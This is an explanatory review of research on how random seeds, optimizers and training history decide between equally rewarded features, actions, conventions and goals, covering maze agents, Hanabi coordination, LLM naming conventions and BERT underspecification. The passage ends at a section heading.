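Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict a network's choice from the number of bits needed to describe the data. A rule costs C bits to describe, plus an average of d extra bits for each of N training examples because its predictions are imperfect. A complex rule becomes cheaper than a simple one when N exceeds

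(C_complex − C_simple) / (d_simple − d_complex).

If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but encodes each example in 0.1 fewer bits, it gives the shorter total description only beyond 10,000 examples. If both rules predict equally well, the simpler rule gives the shorter total description at every dataset size.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with two added cues, the digit's colour and a small pattern at the edge of the image. In one setting, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape as the amount of data increased. In another, they switched from shape to the edge pattern, which predicted the labels better but took more data to learn. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory measures a rule's complexity by how much data networks need to learn it, so it connects learning speed to the choice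 of cue but doesn't explain why networks learn some cues faster.

The choice of optimizer can also affect which feature a network relies on. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on images in which both a handwritten digit and the position of one bright pixel indicated the label. When the digit and the pixel indicated different labels, networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent more often followed the digit, while those trained with Muon more often followed the pixel. Muon is an optimizer that makes each update roughly equally large in all its directions.

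The two-feature model suggests why the optimizer's update rule matters. If both u's always grew at the same speed, their difference would stay constant whatever the network's depth. The three-layer network would then give feature 1 only 50.2% of the output, instead of more than 99.9%.

Architectures also differ in which features they favor. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks to detect whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits was odd or even. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, performed better than simpler networks with noisy labels but worse on features that spanned many bits. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) compared how strongly image models respond to coarse and fine detail. The ratio was 3.18 for one vision transformer, against 1.59 and 0.57 for two convolutional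 networks.

### Two rules and a different winner for each seed

In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) found much less consistent results across seeds. They trained small transformers on artificial documents. Each document states one value for an item several times and later replaces it with another value, stated once. The network must report the current value. "Take the latest value" and "take the rarest value" both give the correct answer on every training document.

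To separate the rules, Liao and Liang edited the documents so that the old value appeared once and the new value appeared several times, including last. The latest value was still correct, but the old value was now the rarest. They measured the fraction of documents in which the edit shifted the network's odds towards the old value, as the rarity rule predicts.

They trained 75 networks, three seeds for each of 25 versions of the data. All were at least 99.9% accurate on unedited documents. But in 13 of the 25 versions, the measured fraction differed by more than 0.3 between seeds, and in eight it was above one half for some seeds and below it for others. In the most extreme case, the three fractions were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. A researcher who had only the first network and another who had only the last could have confidently drawn opposite conclusions about what networks learn from the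 training data.

The data still affected the odds. The average fraction was 0.48 when documents repeated the old value three times and 0.96 when they repeated it twelve times. The number of repetitions also consistently influenced when the network first learned to look up values. Liao and Liang conclude that the data determine when a mechanism appears but not which one.

That conclusion doesn't hold for all features, since colour won in every run of Scimeca and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible if colour's advantage was much larger than the differences between seeds, while the advantage of either rule in the artificial documents was small. This explanation is a guess, because neither study measured both quantities.

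The measurement records only the direction in which the odds moved, and a shift can be too small to change the answer. Not every network kept its rule. In one run, the ability to look up values appeared at about step 4,600, but the measured preference reversed near step 12,000 with no change in accuracy. Each run's seed set both its initial weights and its documents, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

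### What the two-feature model omits

The model gives each feature its own weights, whereas real networks share weights between features. A fully connected linear network with one output has only one component to learn. With two tied features and small initial weights, that component gives each feature half the output at any depth. The competition in the three-layer model therefore depends on each feature having its own weights, as well as on depth. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks were relatively unbiased, while nonlinear ones preferred the more available feature.

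The model also has no gradient noise, and training on random batches alone would add little. The features have identical values in every example, so with two layers, each random step multiplies both weights by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. With three layers, the conserved quantity changes only slightly if the steps are small. Noise can change which feature wins when it affects the features differently, for example when the colour in an image is clear but the shape is blurred. The winner could then depend on the order of the data as well as the initial weights.

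Real features are often only partly redundant. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses images of digits in which colour matches the label 90% of the time and accounts for about a quarter of all variation between images. Networks learn colour early, but colour cannot explain every label, so they can learn the digit from the remaining error. A feature's availability can also depend on the labels. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a misleading feature became more available as its correlation with the correct label increased.

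Even slight differences between the features can make an accidental choice temporary. Suppose each feature in the two-feature model equals x plus independent noise with variance 0.1. Averaging the features reduces the noise, so the best solution uses both equally and has a loss of 0.024, compared with 0.045 for one feature alone. In the three-layer model, feature 1 still dominates at first, after about 28 units of time. But the remaining error keeps feature 2 growing, and after roughly 60 more units it begins to contribute substantially to the prediction. A weight decay of 0.02 would prevent this, and the network would keep relying mainly on the feature that happened to start ahead.

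## Equally rewarded actions and conventions in reinforcement learning

Two actions can earn the same reward, just as two features can predict the same label. But a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data by acting, so it gets more practice at actions it already favours. This can enlarge a small initial preference even though both actions earn the same reward.

### How policy gradient enlarges a preference

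Suppose an agent has three actions, of which actions 1 and 2 pay 1 and action 3 pays 0. The agent's policy, or rule for choosing, gives each action a score zᵢ and picks it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(zᵢ), a rule known as softmax. The expected reward is then s = p₁ + p₂. Policy gradient methods change the scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. With exact gradients and very small steps,

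dz₁/dt = p₁(1 − s), dz₂/dt = p₂(1 − s) and dz₃/dt = −s(1 − s).

Each good action's score rises in proportion to how often the agent already picks it. Let ℓ = z₁ − z₂, which is the log-odds ln(p₁/p₂) between the two good actions. When ℓ is small, p₁ − p₂ is about sℓ/2, so

dℓ/dt ≈ ½s(1 − s)ℓ.

The logarithm of s/(1 − s), the odds of choosing either good action, rises at the rate (3/2)s(1 − s), three times as fast as ln ℓ, so ℓ grows in proportion to the cube root of those odds. Raising s from 1% to 99% multiplies the odds by 9,801 and a small preference by about 21.

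For larger preferences, d³/(1 − d²)² grows exactly in proportion to the odds, where d = (p₁ − p₂)/s. Over the same rise in s, a 51:49 preference becomes about 69:31, and a 60:40 preference becomes about 97:3.

The preference almost stops growing once the agent nearly always succeeds. While the preference is small, the success probability s takes about 144 units of time to rise from 1% to 99%. For the preference to grow by another factor of 4.7, s must reach 99.99%, which takes about 6,600 more units.

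Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same equation for the log-odds and conclude that collapse onto one outcome is unavoidable, even when rewards are equal. In arguing for exponential growth, they assume that an action's advantage (its reward minus the average reward) stays constant. Here the advantage is 1 − s, which falls to zero as the agent learns to succeed. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found that the good answer that is most likely at the start dominates in the limit of infinite training, but a real run may stop long before that.

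As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. The log-odds ℓ then obey dℓ/dt = −2(p₁ − p₂), so the even split becomes an attractor. On a grid with four equally good regions, a standard method concentrated on one, while the modified method found all four.

The same feedback can slow the learning of a better action. In an example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), an agent that began with a 5% chance of picking the best action and a 1% chance of picking a worse one was close to the best policy after 100 steps. When those two probabilities were swapped, the agent took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the worse action.

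### Drift between two good actions

Now suppose the agent has stopped picking action 3 and picks action 1 with probability p. Every choice pays 1, and the agent estimates the gradient from one choice at a time. With step size η, picking action 1 raises ℓ by 2η(1 − p), while picking action 2 lowers it by 2ηp. The expected change is

p · 2η(1 − p) − (1 − p) · 2ηp = 0.

The variance of the change is 4η²p(1 − p), so the policy wanders at random. Evolutionary biologists call the corresponding process in a population neutral drift.

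Starting from an even split, the policy first reaches 99% on one action after an average of about 59/η² choices, or 5,900 if η = 0.1. It can then stay near that action for a very long time, because it rarely samples the other and its steps become tiny. An early preference has little effect on which action reaches 99% first. A policy that starts at 60:40 reaches 99% on its favoured action before the other in only about 54% of runs.

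In a pitchfork, the even split is unstable. If many runs restart from the same slightly uneven state, their average moves further from the even split, whereas under neutral drift the average log-odds stay the same. The three-action agent shows this instability first and then neutral drift. Its preference grows systematically while its success rate is rising, and afterwards only noise changes it.

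Subtracting the average reward can remove the drift as well. GRPO, a common method for training language models, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. As *Reasoning Arena* (2026) explains, a group in which every answer is correct provides no learning signal. Drift returns if the grader randomly rejects some correct answers.

### Inheriting a preference from an earlier model

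Developers usually begin reinforcement learning with a language model that has already learned from text, and they often penalize departures from it. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new policy's answers, where π is the new policy and π₀ the earlier one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty,

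π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β),

where R(y) is the reward for answer y. If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their ratio stays what it was in the earlier model.

For example, suppose the earlier model gives two correct answers with probabilities 6% and 2%, and is wrong otherwise. With β = 0.2, the best policy gives them probabilities of 70% and 23%, still a ratio of three to one. Exact policy gradient without the penalty would reach the same overall success rate with a ratio of about 24 to 1. A run that reaches the penalized optimum therefore keeps the earlier model's ratio between the two answers, and a new reinforcement learning seed would not change it.

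Training doesn't necessarily reach this optimum. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that this form of the penalty penalizes answers to which the earlier model gave low probability, but not the loss of answers to which it gave high probability. If the earlier model splits evenly between two correct answers, dropping one adds a penalty of only β ln 2, or 0.007 units of reward at β = 0.01. Developers may also replace the earlier model with the current one as the reference partway through training, and the penalty then preserves any imbalance that has built up.

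*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that a Qwen 2.5 model's correct answers were less diverse after GRPO than before. On one measure, diversity fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on grade-school mathematics problems and from 0.42 to 0.32 on a harder set. All three of the paper's measures fell on all six benchmarks. Because the comparison covers only correct answers, the loss isn't just the removal of mistakes.

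*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Further training on such a problem can make each attempt more reliable, but it hardly expands what the model can solve, and it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already samples most often.

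*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a collapse in output variety, even with a KL penalty, in small models that choose each symbol based on the previous one. Nearly all outputs became valid, but their variety fell towards zero for all eight random base models. Different runs may still have kept different outputs.

### Choosing a lever with a stranger

An arbitrary choice matters more when a partner must make the same one. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same lever from the first nine, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if their choices differ.

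In self-play, an agent trains with the partner it will later play with, and the pair settles on one of the nine better levers. Players from two separately trained pairs choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do much better by choosing the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one they can single out without breaking a tie.

With two equally good levers, this is very close to the pitchfork. If both players choose the first lever with probability ½ + x, exact policy gradient gives

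dx/dt = ¼x(1 − 4x²)².

The even split is unstable, and the players move towards one lever or the other. A lever becomes more rewarding as the partner uses it more, which isn't true of the lone agent's two good actions. The preference therefore keeps growing until the players nearly always choose the same lever.

Adding a reward for randomness, equal to τ times the policy's entropy, creates an actual pitchfork bifurcation as τ varies. The even split is stable when τ is above ½. Below that value, two mirror-image policies branch off, and at τ = 0.4 each chooses one lever about 86% of the time.

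Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, instead trains each agent with a partner whose labels are shuffled by a random symmetry of the game. If each player chooses the 0.9 lever with probability q, their expected reward is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is highest at q = 1. In 30 runs, Other-Play agents coordinated on that lever with their training partners and with partners they had not trained with.

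The objective has a second, much lower local maximum at q = 0. Exact gradient ascent leads there from any q below about 11%, and a uniform policy starts at 10%. The successful runs must therefore have started from a different policy or used different updates.

### Conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. They share information through a limited supply of hints about colour or number. The maximum score is 25. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used colour swaps as the symmetries for Other-Play. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three seeds per design.

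| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction, which trains the agent to predict whether a card is playable, helped more on its own than Other-Play did. The self-play agents played almost equally well with their training partners but had incompatible conventions. For example, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

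These scores reflect differences in both seeds and network designs. A separately published self-play agent, which Hu and colleagues chose for its compatibility with others, scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Twenty board-game players averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with this self-play agent.

Other-Play can't rule out every arbitrary convention. For example, one agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and swapping colours leaves that rule unchanged. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proves that separately trained agents can choose policies that are equally good under Other-Play but incompatible with each other. The paper adds a tie-breaking rule, then argues that a problem that requires arbitrary tie-breaking does not reflect the original aim.

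Later work found that training details matter a great deal. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that a large reward for randomness during training, followed by always choosing the most likely action, greatly improved play between agents trained from different seeds. This result agrees with the two-lever calculation, but the method would fail in the ten-lever game. When partners choose almost uniformly, the 0.9 lever earns only 0.09 on average and each of the others earns 0.10, so the players would return to an arbitrary choice among the nine.

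Self-play doesn't always produce incompatible agents. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), an agent trained by self-play did as well with versions from other seeds as with itself, although the comparison used only three seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative game, using 11 versions of the training code. Average scores were 4.89 between seeds of the same version and 4.85 between versions, so these code differences caused no noticeable extra miscoordination.

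### Naming conventions among language models

Groups of language models can develop conventions without changes to their weights. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model and asked each to choose a name from a list. Copies earned 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt included a record of its last five interactions but didn't mention a wider group.

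The groups each settled on a shared name, but they settled on some names much more often than others, even when individual models showed no significant initial preference. With the names Q and M, for example, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in the first interaction and 48.7% in the second, but 56.3% in the third.

The bias came from how the model responded to its history. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 84.8% of the time. With the names swapped throughout that history, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The model's responses were asymmetric even though the rewards were symmetric, so the group was like a ball on the earlier surface with two equally low valleys and sloping ground between them.

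Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may recognize the game from their training data. When they described the setup to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and knew to repeat a successful choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this knowledge doesn't specify which name should become the convention. The objection weakens the claim that the models invented the idea of a convention, but it doesn't explain the collective bias.

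Group size affects how much chance matters. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated larger groups using response probabilities from real models. With the words "White" and "African", groups based on GPT-4o settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the group grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and words. Some groups settled on the word their members initially disfavoured.

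Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains the effect as a contest between bias and neutral drift. In Tanaka's model, agents learn from one another's sampled words without any reward. If a small bias h favours one of two words, that word wins with probability of about

1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α)),

where N is the number of agents, m the number of words per message and α how strongly an agent responds to each message. With h = 0.01, m = 1 and α = 0.2, the favoured word wins about 60% of the time among 8 agents and practically always among 800. In experiments with GPT-4o, the winner varied between runs with 8 agents, while "Cat" consistently beat "Dog" with 800.

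### When language models guess a convention

Without a shared history, language models have to guess which convention a partner will use. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tests this with a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which. The first player can send a free signal with a light, or give up 5 points to show the animal directly. The players gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Signalling therefore earns 10 points if the players share a code but averages 0 if they each choose one at random, whereas showing the animal guarantees 5.

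Many models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "light on" naturally meant cat, while GPT-5.2 reasoned that it meant dog. GPT-5.2 showed the animal about 75% of the time, but this fell to 5% when it was told that its partner was an identical copy, even though the copies had no consistent code. More capable models did not reliably do better.

Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions, and the models consistently chose to show the animal. The rule was a disadvantage in other games, where players had time to establish a convention together, because the models kept taking the safe option and never formed one.

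## Maze agents retrained with different random seeds

Maze agents give a simpler test of whether a new seed changes a goal, because a maze agent has no partner to match and no earlier model from which to inherit a preference. Langosco and colleagues trained theirs for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. They placed the yellow gem and the red line at random so that position could not favour either. They measured the agent's 89% preference for the gem on 102 test mazes. They used several seeds but do not report separate figures for each.

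Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a weakness in the test images. The agent sees each maze at 64 × 64 pixels, and shrinking the image to that size made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Suppose the two disappear independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, choosing at random if it sees both or neither. It would reach the gem first in about 65% of mazes. Poor visibility could therefore explain part of the 89%, but not all of it.

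### A smaller maze and many more agents

To remove this problem, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a 5 × 5 maze with no dead ends, drew the objects in pure colours, and ended each episode when the agent reached either object. Training each one took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

In the main experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each one on the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time when the second object was invisible, so they counted 80% as a full preference. They measured competence by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent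 and 96 for one moving at random.

Most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With 1,000 mazes per agent, the standard error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so test noise can't explain these differences between agents.

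### Which colour channel an agent uses

The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. Suppose an agent uses only one channel and chooses the line when it sees two objects in that channel. The table gives its choices.

| Objects on offer | Agent using red | Agent using green |
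|---|---|---|
| Red line, yellow gem | Line (sees both) | Gem (sees only the gem) |
| Green line, yellow gem | Gem (sees only the gem) | Line (sees both) |
| Red line, green line | Red line | Green line |

The same agent can therefore seem to choose by colour in one test and by shape in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that much of the apparent preference for colour over shape comes from an arbitrary choice of channel.

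They suspected that the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the channels, had made green more useful than red. So they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines looked much more alike, and when the agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels.

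If the channel account is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). Some agents clearly did not fit this pattern. One preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned both shape and colour.

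Another result doesn't fit. A red line on a black background is visible in only one channel, so agents trained to reach it have no choice of channel. Yet when Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered 100 such agents a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued each. They don't explain this split. In a related test, these agents seemed to avoid green lines, perhaps because they treated green like a wall. Yellow contains green, so some may have avoided the yellow line for the same reason, but nobody has tested this.

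### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, was both highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The cause is unknown, but an agent that relied on the blue channel would behave this way, since yellow contains no blue.

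A single case is not enough to estimate precisely how common such agents are. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92. If the true rate is 1 in 512, an experiment with 100 seeds has only an 18% chance of producing one. A developer who trains a single large model and a few small replicas would almost certainly miss a behaviour this rare.

### Is the choice a pitchfork?

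These experiments show that retraining with a new seed can change which object an agent pursues, usually without much loss of competence. The choice between red and green is close to symmetric. On a black background, swapping the red and green channels leaves the background and the yellow line unchanged, so only the colours of the walls and the mouse that represents the agent can break the symmetry. They may have broken it slightly, since only the agents that preferred the red line, not those that preferred the green line, lost some competence. The textured backgrounds broke it much more, like a larger bias h in the imperfect pitchfork.

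But an even split among finished agents doesn't show that a symmetric state lost its stability. Well past a pitchfork bifurcation, few runs should remain near the middle, and here many did. Competition between two features can also leave a mixture of both, as in the two-layer model of equally predictive features.

To look for a pitchfork, researchers could save copies of each agent during training and measure each copy's preference between red and green lines. The preferences should start in one cluster and split into two. Researchers could then restart training many times from a copy with no preference. If having no preference is unstable, some runs should move toward preferring red and others toward preferring green.

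In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed an agent's behaviour through training. Its goal was a piece of cheese, placed in the top-left corner of a grid in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition, the reward it was missing fell sharply and a measure of the policy's complexity rose. These behaviours are successive stages of learning, not mirror-image goals that different runs split between.

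### How earlier goals affect later ones

A goal can also depend on what an agent learned before. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. They started with 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent further on one of eight red or black goals, which added 96 agents and brought the total in the main analysis to 108.

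Each agent was tested for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape absent from training. Each training maze had contained only one object, so nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between two.

To check whether each agent's choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave every object a score for that agent, like a chess rating, and assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determines how often the agent picks one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in an average of 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The average covers all 298 agents in the study, including 190 from further experiments, most of which added a second, unrewarded object during training. An agent's choices were therefore consistent enough for one score per object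 to describe most of them.

On average, shape influenced the choices more than colour. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the walls, was the weakest. This pattern did not hold for every training object. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects.

Agents kept goals they had learned early in training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. Early goals could also inhibit later ones. After training on a red diamond, further training on a red cross mostly strengthened the preference for red, and the agent valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

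### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from the list of training goals. It describes an object by a vector φ of ten features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. Ten hidden numbers, w, describe the agent. A 10 × 10 matrix S, the same for every agent, converts them into the object's value,

v = φ · Sw.

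An agent offered objects a and b reaches a first with probability

e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 represents reaching neither object before time runs out.

The model then simulates training by adjusting w with 100 steps of gradient ascent on p + τh(p), where p is the probability of reaching the goal, h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy, and τ sets the weight given to entropy. Each stage starts with the final w from the previous one. Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a common starting value for w, 57 numbers in total, to the observed choices of all 298 agents.

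Without a second object in training, the goal's value settles at 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the value is 1.43 and the agent reaches the goal with probability 81%. The matrix SSᵀ determines how much of that value each feature receives. The table applies the formula with the fitted matrix, starting from w = 0 for simplicity.

| Training goals | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
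|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

Training on the red diamond gives a red cross a value of 0.60, because both are red. The red cross then needs only another 0.83 to reach 1.43, so the cross shape gains less than it would from a fresh start. Reversing the training order more than doubles the final value of the cross.

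The full model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases when its predictions included the chance of reaching neither object, and in 79.0% when Brown and Young compared only the two objects. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its average error was barely higher on held-out training histories (0.153, compared with 0.151). A version that used only the last goal scored 77.3% and 71.7%, respectively.

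The order in which the agents learned the goals mattered much less than one might infer from the table. A version of the model that assumed the agent had learned all the goals simultaneously scored 87.1% and 78.6%, almost as well as the full model. The difference was clearer when Brown and Young fitted both versions to agents with one training stage and predicted the choices of agents with two. The error was then 0.202 for the simultaneous version and 0.185 for the full model.

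### History and chance

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and the appendices contain no repeated runs. They argue that the many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is reasonable for average trends, because chance differences between runs partly cancel. The study therefore shows that preferences depend on training history, but not how much two agents with the same history would differ by chance.

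There are also fewer independent runs than agents. The 96 two-stage agents are copies of the first 12 with further training, so an accident in one early run could affect eight later agents and look like a persistent effect of the first goal. Among the single-stage agents, the evidence that crosses are especially influential comes from three networks.

The model's predictions from training history had an error of 0.151, compared with 0.092 for scores fitted separately to each agent's observed choices. This gap roughly indicates how much differences between seeds could matter, but effects of history that the model doesn't capture could also account for some of it. Training several agents with different seeds on each history would separate the two.

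### Colour against shape

The two studies seem to disagree about whether agents prefer colour or shape because they tested different things. Yellow uses both the red and green channels, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek's "wrong" colours each matched yellow in one channel. Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each use a separate channel. The agents that chose a green line over a yellow gem probably saw both objects in the green channel, in which case shape determined their choice in the 2023 study too.

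The size of the objects may also matter. In the largest of the original mazes, an object covered only a few pixels, too few to show its shape clearly. Brown and Young's objects each had a 16 × 16 pixel cell. Hermann and colleagues found that an image classifier could rely more on an object that covered more of the image, even when that object predicted the label less reliably. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because shapes were visible in the 5 × 5 maze.

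Brown and Young attribute the strength of shape to the built-in biases of convolutional networks, the kind of image network they used. They cite *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), in which Ritter, Barrett and colleagues trained 15 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each network matched an object either to one of the same shape or to one of the same colour. On average the networks chose shape 62.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points between seeds, although their classification accuracy was almost identical. Changing the seed affected how strongly the networks preferred shape much more than whether they preferred it.

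But Ritter and colleagues attribute that preference to the photographs and their labels as well as the network. In experiments by Scimeca and colleagues and by Hermann and Lampinen, convolutional networks favoured colour when colour and shape were equally predictive, so the architecture alone doesn't explain which feature a network prefers. The maze studies also differed in their networks, length of training and wall colours, any of which could have contributed. Repeating Brown and Young's experiment with yellow goals and several object sizes would test the most likely explanations.

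### Separating initial weights from training levels

Each of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's seeds set both the initial weights and the training mazes. Either of these, or the random actions an agent took while learning, could have determined its preference.

Earlier work on reinforcement learning has separated some of these influences, but it measured scores instead of goals. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained pairs of agents to control simulated bodies from images. The agents in each pair shared their initial weights and first experiences, but all later randomness was independent. Across ten pairs on each of five tasks, the correlation between paired agents' scores was close to zero. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) varied one source of randomness at a time. Scores varied more when the initial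 weights changed than when the exploration did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The same approach would work for the choice between red and green lines on a black background. An experimenter could combine 20 sets of initial weights with 20 sets of training mazes and train two agents for each of the 400 combinations, with all other sources of randomness independent. At 40 minutes per agent, this would take about 530 hours on one graphics processor.

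If initial weights determine the preference, agents with the same weights should agree even when trained in different mazes. If the mazes determine it, agents trained in the same mazes should agree whatever their initial weights. The preference might also depend on the combination of the two, in which case agents would agree only when they shared both. If even those agents often disagreed, the cause would have to be something later in training, such as their random actions or the order in which they learned from their experiences.

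## Language models retrained with different random seeds

Pre-training teaches a language model with random initial weights to predict text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning often follows. Each of these stages has its own random draws. Pre-training usually takes far more compute than the later stages, so most experiments with repeated seeds rerun only fine-tuning.

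### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of a small final layer that gives the answer.

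On new examples like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs of sentences that share their words but not their meaning, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". A copy that labels one sentence as implying the other whenever they share words gets all these pairs wrong. The table gives the range of accuracy for five kinds of pair.

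| Construction | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive verb | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The seed made a large difference to the first four constructions and almost none to passives, which nearly every copy got wrong.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Training-equivalent goals are one form of underspecification.

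Some apparent differences between seeds come only from small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples. About 93% of the variance therefore came from the particular examples in the test. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from real differences between the trained models. The range from 0% to 66% on the swapped sentences is also much too wide to be test noise.

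### Repeating pre-training

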